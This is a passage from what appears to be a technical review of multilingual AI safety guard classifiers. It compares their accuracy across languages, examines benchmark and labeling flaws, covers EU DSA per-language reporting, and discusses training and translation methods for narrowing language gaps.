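| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

An F1 of 2.3 means WildGuard caught only about 1% of the harmful items in Tamil. Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same text, so poor translation can't explain WildGuard's result. Amazon's service did no better in Chinese than in Tamil, even though Chinese text is abundant.

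The high scores are harder to interpret because about 77% of RabakBench's items are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 87, higher than any tested guard's average. With so few harmless items, wrongly flagging them barely lowers a guard's F1. Llama Guard 4 has its best RabakBench score in Tamil, but it wrongly flagged 45% of harmless Tamil prompts on SEA-SafeguardBench.

Another bias comes from the prompts written to fool five existing guards: Llama Guard 3, a Singaporean guard called LionGuard, and the services of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. About a fifth of the Singlish items are in the test because at least one of these guards misjudged them. This probably lowers the five guards' scores most in Singlish, which would make the other languages look better by comparison.

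### Who decides what is harmful

Every error rate depends on labels, and in low-resource languages very few people may have checked them. For UbuntuGuard, Abdullahi and colleagues set the minimum grade for translations with help from only one volunteer in each of four languages. They applied the same minimum to the other languages, including Nyanja and Luganda, without a native speaker's help. Nobody knows whether a 70 from their GPT-based grading means the same in Nyanja as in Swahili, and the team acknowledge that they assumed it does by using a single cut-off.

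A large group of contributors can still be unrepresentative. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries contributed prompts, but about two-thirds of them were from Egypt. A classifier could do well on the Egyptian prompts but badly on Moroccan ones.

Native speakers may also disagree with each other. Annotator agreement on the English items in HASOC was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If annotators split evenly on an item, whether a classifier's answer counts as an error depends on whose norms the benchmark adopted. Results for these items should be reported separately.

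Developers increasingly use language models as judges. For RabakBench, six people fluent in Singlish labeled 50 items, and the team chose the three models that agreed with them most. These models then labeled all the Singlish items by majority vote. The three models' individual agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.70, which is good, but 50 items are too few to check six categories of harm closely.

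Majority voting helps most when models make different mistakes. If each of three models mislabels 10% of items and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere in between. Their labels could also raise the scores of guards that tend to make the same mistakes. For instance, OpenAI made one of the three labeling models and also gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the second-highest average.

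The team copied the Singlish labels to the translations, so no model had to judge harm in Tamil. But an item that changed meaning in translation kept its old label.

Automatic tools can also fail in the languages where they are most needed. Chua and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how similar each translation was to its original. The 20 expert-approved reference translations in each language averaged 72.9 in Malay, 66.6 in Chinese and 30.8 in Tamil. Since experts had approved all of them, the low Tamil score probably reflects the embedding model's poor handling of Tamil. When GPT-4o mini translated its own output back into Singlish and the team compared the result with the original, Tamil scored highest of the three, at 80.5. People who read Tamil are needed to judge which measure is more accurate.

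### How many items are enough?

Small test sets can create gaps by chance. If a classifier errs on a share p of n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In UbuntuGuard, with everything in the African language, the error rate was 44% on 39 Nyanja items and 24% on 435 Swahili items. For one model and independent items, the margins are:

- Nyanja: 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 39) = 0.156, or about 16 points either way.
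- Swahili: 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 435) = 0.040, or about 4 points either way.

The margin for the difference between two languages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Nyanja and Swahili it is about 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Luganda has 74 items and an error rate of 42%, which is 2 points from Nyanja's, with a margin of 19 points for the difference.

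UbuntuGuard doesn't quite meet the formula's assumptions. Its published rates are averages over several models, which reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities but not the chance variation in which 39 items remained after filtering. The items also came in pairs of one compliant and one violating conversation. A guard that flags everything gets exactly one of each pair right, so its error rate varies less than the formula predicts. The rate varies more than predicted for a guard that tends to misclassify both conversations on unfamiliar topics.

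Recall is even less certain, because it depends only on the harmful items. If about 20 of the 39 Nyanja conversations contain violations and a guard catches 12, its recall is 60%, with a margin of error of 21 points.

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many items. Reducing the Nyanja margin to 5 points would take about 380 items, nearly ten times the current number.

Published margins of error can be wrong. RabakBench gives the Singlish score of Amazon's service a range of 66.42 to 66.58, less than a tenth of a point either way. With about 1,030 harmful items, the margin for recall alone could be as much as 3 points. The team calculated the range by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the items. They may have mistakenly reported the uncertainty in the average of those scores instead of their spread.

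### A protocol for comparing languages

Mustafa and Wu recommend using native data and local categories of harm, reporting results by language, measuring false positives, covering dialects and testing under realistic conditions. An operator comparing languages could apply much of this as follows.

1. **Use matched items.** Each message should exist in both languages, with some starting as native text and others as English. This keeps the content the same and also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of 300 harmful messages in English and 80% in another language. With unrelated messages, the margin on that 10-point gap is 5.7 points. With matched ones, if the classifier catches 36 only in English and 6 only in the other language, it falls to 4.1.

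2. **Have native speakers review every item.** At least two people from different regions should independently check the meaning, the wording and the label. Otherwise the test may count translation faults as classifier errors. The operator should report results on disputed items separately.

3. **Compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate.** For each language, the operator finds the threshold at which the classifier flags, say, 5% of harmless messages, then measures recall on other items. This separates poor ability from a badly placed threshold. In the invented example in the previous section, a poorly known language had a recall of 31% or 93% depending on the classifier's default. At a 5% false-positive rate, its recall is 26% in both cases, compared with 99% in English. The operator should also report both error rates at the threshold it will actually use, since those are the errors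 that users will face.

4. **Report every language separately, with margins.** Dialects and mixed-language messages need their own results too. The false-positive rate needs plenty of harmless items, since a rate of 5% has a margin of about 4 points with 100 items and 2 points with 500.

5. **Report the worst language as well as the average.** If recall is 90% in nine languages and 30% in a tenth, the average is still 84%. The lowest score can also be bad luck. If true recall were 80% in all ten languages and each had 50 harmful items, the lowest score would typically be about 71%. The operator should retest the worst language on new items before drawing conclusions.

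6. **Repeat the test after compression.** When Meta compressed Llama Guard for phones, the false-positive rate fell slightly in English but rose on average in the other languages. A test of the original model would have missed this. The operator needs to test the exact version it will release, and to set the thresholds again, because compression can shift the scores.

The cost of this review is modest for a large company. Two reviewers who each spend a minute per item on 300 harmful and 500 harmless items need about 27 hours in total per language, which would cost around $1,440 at the highest rate the RTP-LX team paid. Writing native items would take longer, and in some languages a shortage of reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

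### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to publish accuracy figures by language, though for classifiers of social media posts rather than guard models for chatbots. Article 15 covers reporting by online services in general. Providers must report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

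Article 42 additionally requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months. The text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* also requires them to state how many people they assign to moderation in each applicable official language. Another clause requires indicators of accuracy "broken down by each official language of the Member States", as quoted in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

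Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall for each of the 24 official EU languages. The first reports using it were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues checked eight social media platforms' reports for the second half of 2025.

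| Platform | Accuracy figures |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country instead of language |
| Pinterest | No breakdown |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain, because another passage in the same study describes its figures as being by country.

Maltese and Irish are the obvious test of this rule, since both have far less text than most official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram are the only platforms certain to have reported figures for both. A figure for Ireland would hide failures in Irish, because most posts there are in English. TikTok confused the two in its data on staff, using the code for Ireland instead of the code for the Irish language.

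Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. The company said it covered at least one official language of every EU member state. English-speaking moderators alone would be enough to meet that standard in Malta and Ireland, where English is also an official language.

Even a complete table can mislead if readers look only at accuracy. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. These figures are compatible because few posts break the rules. Suppose 500 of 100,000 Maltese posts break them, and the system catches 260 and wrongly flags 11 others. It misses nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy is 99.7%, which rounds to 100%. A system that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5% on the same posts.

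YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content but a recall of only 0.15%. This recall is so low that YouTube may be calculating it differently from the other platforms. Until platforms explain how they sample and label posts, readers can't safely compare figures across companies.

Outsiders can do little to check the figures by language. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the EU's public database of moderation decisions, points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the moderated content in the database. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), by Denmark's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, concluded from the eight largest platforms' reports that the platforms give EU languages unequal priority. Snapchat said in its report that it gave figures by country because it generally doesn't track the language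 of content. The law also doesn't require figures for languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak but which aren't among the EU's 24 official languages.

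## Which training methods narrow the gap?

Training on safety examples in many languages has the best evidence, even when the examples are machine translations. Choosing the languages carefully, writing examples about local life and training the classifier to reason can help further, but the gains are smaller or have been tested more narrowly. Several of these methods have never been tried on a small classifier.

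### Translating English safety data

Most safety data is in English, so the cheapest way to get examples in another language is to translate them and keep their labels. Kumar and colleagues did this on a large scale for PolyGuard, assembling its 1.91 million training examples in three steps:

1. They took WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and chatbot replies, and had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assign each item to categories of harm. A much larger Llama model settled disagreements.
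2. They translated the collection into 16 languages with two open translation models and copied the English labels. This step produced most of the training set, about 1.47 million examples.
3. They added about 430,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots in various languages. GPT-4o alone labeled these, because Llama Guard 3 does poorly outside English.

The model that translates the training data has to suit the language. The team tested two models, NLLB and TowerInstruct, the second of which covers nine of the 16 languages. GPT-4o graded their translations of 1,725 prompts. In Chinese, it rated 1,202 of TowerInstruct's translations entirely correct, compared with 636 of NLLB's. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't cover, it rated 7 of TowerInstruct's translations entirely correct, compared with 1,470 of NLLB's. The team therefore used NLLB for Hindi and six other languages. A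 developer who tested only Chinese and then used TowerInstruct for every language would have trained the classifier on Hindi translations that nearly all contained errors.

Three annotators then checked each of 50 items per language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, from 76 in Japanese to 85 in Hindi. They also judged whether each original and its translation were harmful. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.76 in Japanese. Translation therefore seems to have rarely changed whether a text was harmful. But about half of the items came from the test set, so only some 400 represent well over a million training translations. The same people also judged both versions of each item, which makes agreement more likely.

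Bad translations may do less damage in training than in testing. Kumar and colleagues removed translations that an automatic grader rated poorly, then retrained two of their safety classifiers. The 7-billion-parameter classifier got worse on most tests, while an 8-billion-parameter one with a different base model got better. The researchers suggest that clumsy training text may resemble the messy text in some of the tests.

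Adding real conversations to the translated training data helped the smallest model most. On eight sets of harmful text, five of them in English, it raised the average recall of the 0.5-billion-parameter version from 75% to 79%. The two larger versions gained 1.5 points or less. Trained on the conversations alone, the smallest version had a recall of only 72%, while both larger ones did better than with the mixture. A small classifier may need both kinds of data, or it may just need more data, since the translated set was more than three times as large as the set of conversations.

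Nvidia's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measure of what translated data adds. It compares guards built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The guard trained only on English had an average F1 of 64.2 over eight test sets in up to nine languages, while the one also trained on translations scored 81.7. Both sizes of SEALGuard gained far more from training in each language, but on an easier test.

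Translation works least well for the low-resource languages that need it most. Kumar and colleagues say they could not extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because no good enough models were available for those languages. The failed Tumbuka translations in UbuntuGuard illustrate the problem.

### Transfer from a few chosen languages

CREST avoids translating the training data into every language. Bansal and Mishra, who work for the AI security company Repello AI, chose its 13 training languages as follows:

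1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages and used XLM-R to turn each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. They averaged the lists for each language, so that each language became one point in XLM-R's representation space.
3. They grouped nearby points into eight clusters.
4. They picked one to three better-resourced languages from each cluster and trained the classifier on about 30,000 English examples and their translations into the other twelve.

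Some clusters follow language families, but others are harder to explain. One contains Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Oromo, Xhosa and Malagasy. Amharic is unrelated to Swahili and has its own script, so these languages may share little except that XLM-R saw little text in any of them. Swahili is the cluster's only training language, and of the other six, only Hausa has published scores. The stated reason for using eight clusters, that this number gives "maximal inertia", is also puzzling, because inertia measures the spread within clusters and is always greatest when there is only one.

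Bansal and Mishra tested transfer between languages by training each classifier on a single language. The one trained on Hindi had an average F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for the one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored 86.1, slightly higher than the 85.6 for the one trained on Sindhi. But the Assamese and Sindhi training examples were machine translations, so the result doesn't show that Hindi examples can replace those written by Assamese speakers.

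The choice of cluster mattered less than the method implies. Training on a distant language scored within 4 points of training on one from the right cluster. Across six South Asian languages, training on Hindi scored 86.3 and training on Chinese scored 82.7. Across six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese scored 85.8 and training on Hindi scored 85.1.

The difference in F1 score between the two sizes of CREST varies by language. Scores are averaged over six tests. The last row covers the eleven languages that are low-resource by the paper's definition and were tested but left out of safety training.

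| Language | 279 million parameters | 560 million parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 | 0.6 |
| Afrikaans | 82.7 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Hausa | 79.1 | 83.9 | 4.8 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 | 7.0 |
| Average of 11 unseen languages | 81.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 |

Bansal and Mishra interpret the larger model's advantage as a sign that it overcomes capacity dilution. But the larger model was also trained for four passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller one, so the gains may not all come from size. The gap between English and the eleven languages narrows only from 2.2 points to 1.6.

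Four of the six tests contain only harmful items, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. Results are worse on the other two. On the Aegis test, which comes from the same source as the training data, the gap between English and the eleven languages is 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the larger model widens the gap from 1.5 points to 4.4. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 67 on that test. The smaller model scores 70.4 in English, 66.4 in Hausa and 62.4 in Thai, so it can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Hausa or Thai.

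False alarms are a problem in English too. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The two sizes score 67.0 and 69.8 on it, compared with about 62 for a classifier that flags everything.

The non-English versions of the six tests are all machine translations. CREST has mixed results on two datasets whose examples reflect local norms. On IndicSafe, a South Asian dataset, CREST's two sizes score 80.5 and 81.8 in the original languages and 83.7 and 84.9 on the English version. A gap of about 3 points is encouraging for models this size, although the 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard scores higher on the English version, at 89.7.

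On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which contains only harmful questions, the smaller CREST scores 69.4 and the larger one 56.8, which means recall of about 53% and 40%. The questions are probably in English, since the comparison includes an English-only guard, so the cultural content seems to cause the difficulty. The larger model trained for longer, which may have fitted it more closely to its translated examples, but Bansal and Mishra don't test this. Outsiders can't easily test it either, because the company has released only the smaller model.

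CREST's best result is on a set of harmful prompts that mix languages (code-switching). Its two sizes catch about 87% and 86% of them, compared with about 75% for the 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard and 62% for Llama Guard 3. But GPT-4 wrote these prompts by combining translations of the same request, and people who grow up with two languages mix them differently. The set also has no harmless mixed-language messages, so it can't show whether CREST flags messages just because they mix languages.

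### Examples made for a region

Translated English examples leave out local harms, so some developers change the examples before translating them. For CultureGuard, Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia had one language model pick out the English examples that depend on a particular culture and another rewrite them for the target culture. A request for jokes about Jews might become a request for jokes about Sikhs in the version for India. Four models then labeled each resulting example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original.

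Google Translate produced the final text. The team then translated it back into English and discarded it if an English guard now gave a different label. This filter can be run without anyone who reads the target language, but it relies on good translation in both directions, so it could discard many sound examples in a low-resource language.

Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 from 81.7 to 82.8, but slightly lowered the score on the locally adapted prompts of RTP-LX, from 90.4 to 89.9. Adding synthetic jailbreaks and stricter filtering brought the average to 84.2. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and the rewriting model sometimes made only superficial changes or none. The gain from adaptation may therefore be small more because the adaptation was weak than because local examples have little value.

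*SEA-Guard* describes a more ambitious approach, in which language models write examples about Southeast Asia from scratch. Each example starts with a country, a topic (one of 53, such as food prohibitions or elections), a type of request and an intended level of harm. One model turns these into detailed instructions. Another writes the prompt in English and in a local language, playing one of six characters, such as a foreign visitor or a local person of a certain generation. Four chatbots then reply to the prompts.

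To label an example, a model scores it ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the team averages the scores. Averages below 0.33 count as safe, those above 0.66 as harmful, and those in between as sensitive. If three scores are 0.5, five are 0.75 and two are 1, the average is 0.725 and the example is labeled harmful.

The team also removed examples whose labels a simple word-counting model could predict. In synthetic data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a classifier could learn to detect that difference instead of harm. About 870,000 examples per language remained, roughly ten times as many as in PolyGuard's translated set.

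Thirty-two native speakers each reviewed 100 examples. They rated 79.5% good, 12.3% awkwardly written but correctly labeled, and 8.2% poor in both respects. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the model had mixed in Thai and English. Four reviewers spoke Burmese, so about 400 of the 3,200 examples would have been in Burmese. If those 400 included more than half of the 264 poor examples, about a third or more of the Burmese examples were poor.

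Even so, SEA-Guard does well in Burmese on prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics. The table shows the gaps in F1 between the English versions of these prompts and the originals. Of the seven languages, PolyGuard had training examples only in Thai, while SEA-Guard had them in all seven.

| Language | PolyGuard 7B | PolyGuard 0.5B | SEA-Guard 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | −2.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
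| Indonesian | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Malay | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Tamil | 22.7 | 54.5 | 6.9 |
| Tagalog | 7.5 | 62.4 | 2.0 |
| Burmese | 11.9 | 70.6 | 9.0 |

These results are among the most useful on small classifiers because the prompts are native and the table reports each language separately. The small PolyGuard is nearly as good in Thai as in English, so translated training data can work for a model with half a billion parameters. It also transfers well to Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, probably because its base model was trained on plenty of text in those languages. It fails almost completely in Tamil, Tagalog and Burmese, though the larger PolyGuard still performs adequately in Tagalog and Burmese.

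SEA-Guard avoids this collapse, but we can't tell from the comparison how much its training data contributes, because it also has eight times as many parameters as the small PolyGuard and builds on a model already adapted to the region. The same team also made both SEA-Guard and the test, using similar topics. SEA-Guard has a higher average F1 in the local languages than Qwen3Guard 8B (89.7 versus 85.3), but not a smaller average gap (4.3 points versus 3.0).

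Larger models still do somewhat better after this training. The three versions of SEA-Guard score almost the same on chatbot replies, but on the general prompts, F1 is higher for the 12-billion-parameter version than for the 4-billion version, by 1.4 points in English, 4.6 in Tamil and 3.9 in Burmese. In Burmese, estimated recall rises from 74% to 85%, but the false-positive rate also rises, from 21.5% to 29.5%. The largest version uses a different base model, but the pattern is similar between the 4- and 8-billion versions, with gains of 0.6 points in English, 2.3 in Tamil and 2.8 in Burmese.

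The team decided against a version with about half a billion parameters, calling models of that size unreliable and citing PolyGuard's weak results. Those results don't establish that models of that size are unreliable, because PolyGuard had no training examples in the languages where it performed worst.

### Training the classifier to reason

A generative guard can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained one called ConsistentGuard, with 3 billion parameters, from only 1,000 English examples. They did this in three stages:

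1. A much larger model, DeepSeek V3, wrote a short explanation for each example. It restated the conversation in English, listed the relevant rules and applied them. The small model learned to imitate these explanations.
2. The small model then practiced by reinforcement learning. It wrote several answers to each example, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.
3. The team translated the examples into five languages and looked for cases that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. They trained it to prefer the successful reasoning in the language where it had failed, a step they call alignment.

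In the second stage, an answer earned points for a correct verdict and the right format, and also for

r = sin(πL / 2L*) + 1 − sin(πp / 2)

where L is the length of the reasoning in tokens, L* is the target length (512 tokens) and p is the share of three-token sequences that repeat. The first term is highest, at 1, when the reasoning has exactly the target length. The rest equals 1 when nothing repeats and 0 when everything does, which stops the model from padding its answer to reach the target.

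The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests the model caught after each kind of training.

| Training of the 3B model | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, no reasoning | 94 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 53 | 67 |
| Standard reasoning training | 99 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 76 | 77 |
| Their reasoning training | 94 | 92 | 86 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
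| Their reasoning training plus alignment | 96 | 94 | 84 | 86 | 82 | 81 |

Reasoning training raised the number of requests caught in Bengali from 53 to 81. A standard form of the training also produced most of this gain, 23 of the 28 requests. The model first restates each message in English, so the effect may come from translating the message into a language in which the model already recognizes harm, and may have little to do with careful thought about harm.

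On the two translated sets that also include harmless messages, the final model's macro-F1 is 6.8 and 10.7 points lower in Bengali than in English. The larger gap is on ToxicChat, which was also one of the four sources of training examples. Chen and colleagues observe that reasoning can enlarge the gap between languages.

Explanations can help a human reviewer, but they are sometimes wrong. In the paper's example, a user asks how to set up a camping tent. The model generates an explanation that the user wants a new workout routine, then correctly labels the question harmless. A reviewer who read only the explanation would misunderstand what the user had asked.

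*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to an 8-billion-parameter model, using about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations and then rewrote translated prompts with slang and references to local food and places. The team measured how far each rewritten prompt had moved from the English original by translating it back and comparing the two. Training began with the closest versions and added the more local ones in the second and third rounds. For these later prompts, the model earned extra points for reasoning in the user's language, whereas ConsistentGuard restates everything in English. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

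On RTP-LX, MrGuard scores 91.0 in its five training languages and 86.9 in three it wasn't trained on (French, Hindi and Swahili). GuardReasoner, trained on 127,000 English examples, scores 78.5 and 61.4 in the same two groups. Both are reasoning guards built on Llama 3.1 8B, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. MrGuard's non-English examples probably matter more, even though it has few of them. Yang and colleagues also report F1 scores of 96 to 98 on MultiJail and another set of harmful prompts, but such sets are a poor test for false alarms.

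### Costs and strength of evidence

The methods differ greatly in how much data they need and in whether anyone has tested them in small models or on native text.

| Guard | Training examples | Smallest version | Results on natively written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million in 17 languages | 0.5B | Good in Thai, very poor in Burmese, Tamil and Tagalog |
| CREST | About 30,000, each in 13 languages | 0.28B | Gap of about 3 points in South Asian languages |
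| CultureGuard | 387,000 in 9 languages | 8B | Well-resourced languages only |
| SEA-Guard | 870,000 per language | 4B | Gaps of 2 to 9 points in seven languages |
| ConsistentGuard | 1,000, translated into 5 languages | 3B | None |
| MrGuard | 36,000 in 5 languages | 8B | Mostly well-resourced languages |

SEA-Guard's data took a lot of work to make, with ten judgments on each prompt for safety and ten more each for its country, topic and type of request. A smaller set might do nearly as well, because 200,000 examples per language already gave a competitive average score. The team chose the larger set to cover rare and culturally specific cases better.

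Training a guard to reason takes little compute, but the reasoning slows down each verdict. A plain guard's verdict takes a few tokens, while ConsistentGuard's target is about 500 tokens of reasoning per message. On a phone that produced 30 tokens a second, that would take about 17 seconds. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST is more than ten times as fast as large guards. An operator could let a fast classifier handle most messages and send only the uncertain ones to a reasoning guard. This would help least in a language where the fast classifier makes mistakes with high confidence.

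### Do gains in one language cost another?

ConsistentGuard's training methods may narrow the gap. Between plain fine-tuning and the final version, the model classified 29 more requests correctly in Bengali and 14 more in Hindi, but 8 fewer in Chinese and 1 fewer each in French and Japanese. With 100 requests, a loss of 8 could be partly chance. French scores also fell by about a point on both larger test sets when the team added the alignment stage, which was meant to keep the model's behavior steady in the language where it had succeeded. A developer might accept these losses, since Chinese speakers still end up slightly better protected than Bengali speakers, but Chinese speakers should at least see the figures before an operator switches guards.

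The larger models show no such loss on average. Nvidia trained versions of CultureGuard on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each in 17. F1 on prompts rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. Training on four languages (English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese) thus worked almost as well as training on twelve, but the test included no low-resource language. CultureGuard's many false alarms in UbuntuGuard suggest that the gains don't extend to African languages. The comparison reports only averages, so adding languages could still have lowered the score in an individual language.

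There is less evidence for small models. When Bansal and Mishra trained CREST on Hindi and Chinese together, it scored 87.6 and 87.4 in the two regions, higher than with either language alone. Transfer between the languages seems to have outweighed any competition, although the combined training set was also twice as large. Nobody has published a comparison like Nvidia's for classifiers below 1 billion parameters, the size at which competition between languages is most likely.

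Training for local topics can also conflict with training for general ones. When the SEA-Guard team added ordinary safety data in early experiments, the guard improved on general tests but got worse on culturally specific ones, so they left that data out. On requests for content about sensitive local matters, the 4-billion-parameter version of SEA-Guard flags 57% of prompts labeled safe in English and 49% in the local languages. Qwen3Guard 8B flags 36% in English and 46% in the local languages. Some of the flags are defensible, since the benchmark counts disputed prompts as safe. But SEA-Guard's extra caution is greatest in English, so the region's many English speakers would notice it.

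## Can translation or a larger model fill the gap?

An operator can keep a small classifier and use a translator, a large embedding model, the chatbot itself or a larger classifier to handle languages the small one doesn't know well. Each can help in some languages, but these other models are often weakest in the same languages as the small classifier, and most of these arrangements need a connection to a server.

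### Translating first

*X-Guard* describes a guard that translates messages into English before judging them. It has about 3.7 billion parameters in total and works in three steps:

1. A language detector splits the message into segments and identifies the language of each. English text goes straight to the third step.
2. A translation model turns the other segments into English, one at a time.
3. A 3-billion-parameter classifier takes the English text, writes a short assessment and gives a verdict.

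The translator is based on mBART-50, which covers about 50 languages. X-Guard's developers suspected that the model had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained it further on chatbot replies that Google's service had translated into 132 languages.

In a test of the whole system on 500 replies in English and in translation, accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% in the other languages. Recall fell from 96% to 65%, and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 23%. The classifier always receives English, so its ability in Hausa or Yiddish cannot explain the loss. The errors must come from the language detector, the translator or Google's translation of the test items.

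The scores below average the F1 for harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would give about 50.

| Language | Covered by the original mBART-50 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | 85.0 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 83.4 |
| Burmese | Yes | 77.0 |
| Swahili | Yes | 72.5 |
| Spanish | Yes | 70.9 |
| French | Yes | 70.5 |
| Zulu | No | 70.3 |
| Amharic | No | 65.5 |
| Yoruba | No | 58.1 |
| Hausa | No | 57.5 |
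| Somali | No | 56.9 |
| Yiddish | No | 47.6 |

Translation quality explains much of this pattern. The translator averaged 39.7 in its original languages and 19.1 in the added ones on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The developers think expanding it to 132 languages probably caused the "curse of multilinguality", the drop in performance as a model covers more languages. If so, translating text before classifying it moves the problem from the classifier to the translator.

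French and Spanish are exceptions, scoring below Burmese despite having far more data. Llama Guard 3 8B, which doesn't translate, scored 87.2 in French and 80.6 in Spanish on the same test, but only 72.6 in Hindi. An operator might therefore translate Hindi but not French. The extra training made the Spanish translations worse, which may explain the Spanish score, but it improved the French translations.

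A bad translation can still lead to the right verdict. In one example, a user writes in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, that villagers are suffering and asks how to burn down a government office. The translation begins with the situation in the Gaza Strip and ends with damaging a building's foundations. The classifier flags the translation only because it still mentions damage, and the classifier's written assessment describes a request the user never made.

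Translating segment by segment helps with messages that hide a harmful question between harmless ones in other languages. On 100 mixed-language prompts, half of them harmful, *X-Guard* reports 83% accuracy, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But the language detector can also be wrong. In a published example, it labels Maithili text as Hindi.

### Does translation help on messages people wrote?

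X-Guard's test items are machine translations, which may favor a translator trained on similar text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by Meta, used messages written and labeled by people in 17 languages, including Amharic, Kannada and Levantine Arabic. It compared small toxicity classifiers working in the original language with pipelines that first translated each message into English.

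Each pipeline was scored on how well it ranked toxic messages above harmless ones across all thresholds. Translating messages before classifying them beat classifiers trained on a different kind of data in 13 of 16 languages, but beat classifiers trained on the same kind of messages as the test in only 3 of 7. These counts compare the best pipeline of each type for each language, which an operator couldn't identify in advance without labeled examples. Translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when the alternative was a single multilingual classifier used for all of them.

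Translation helped more in languages with more data and better translators, so it could widen the gap even while improving results in most languages. Translators built on chatbot models also sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Training one of these models specifically for translation reduced refusals in every language but improved accuracy mostly in well-resourced ones.

The study found that in 6 of 7 lower-resource languages, translating a message into English and giving it to a small English classifier worked better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge the original. For AI agents, however, Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translating first only as an untested remedy.

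Translation also adds a delay for everyone who doesn't write in English. *X-Guard* doesn't report how long this delay is. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), translating every question roughly doubled the cost and brought the total time to about 12 seconds per question. The model in that study wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, so translation probably accounted for only part of the time.

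For a plain guard, which generates only a few tokens for its verdict, translation could take most of the time. At 30 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a phone, a 60-token message would take 2 seconds to translate and a 300-token reply would take 10. Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it would also be harder, because a translator often needs the end of a sentence to translate the beginning correctly.

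### A small classifier on a large embedding model

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that the Singapore government uses for English, Chinese, Malay and, to a limited extent, Tamil. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model converts each message into 3,072 numbers. A small classifier with 0.85 million parameters turns these into a score for "unsafe" and scores for six categories of harm. Only the small classifier needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

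The training set has 26,207 texts. Most are comments from Singaporean web forums, and the rest are examples from public English datasets and comments rewritten as chatbot requests. Three language models labeled each text, and the team dropped texts that received conflicting labels. Apart from the mixed-language Singlish comments, the set contains almost no Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so the guard depends on the embedding model to relate these languages to its training data.

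With the same architecture, training on only the local comments, about 20,000 of them, gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for training on only public English datasets of general safety data. Training on both gave 81.5.

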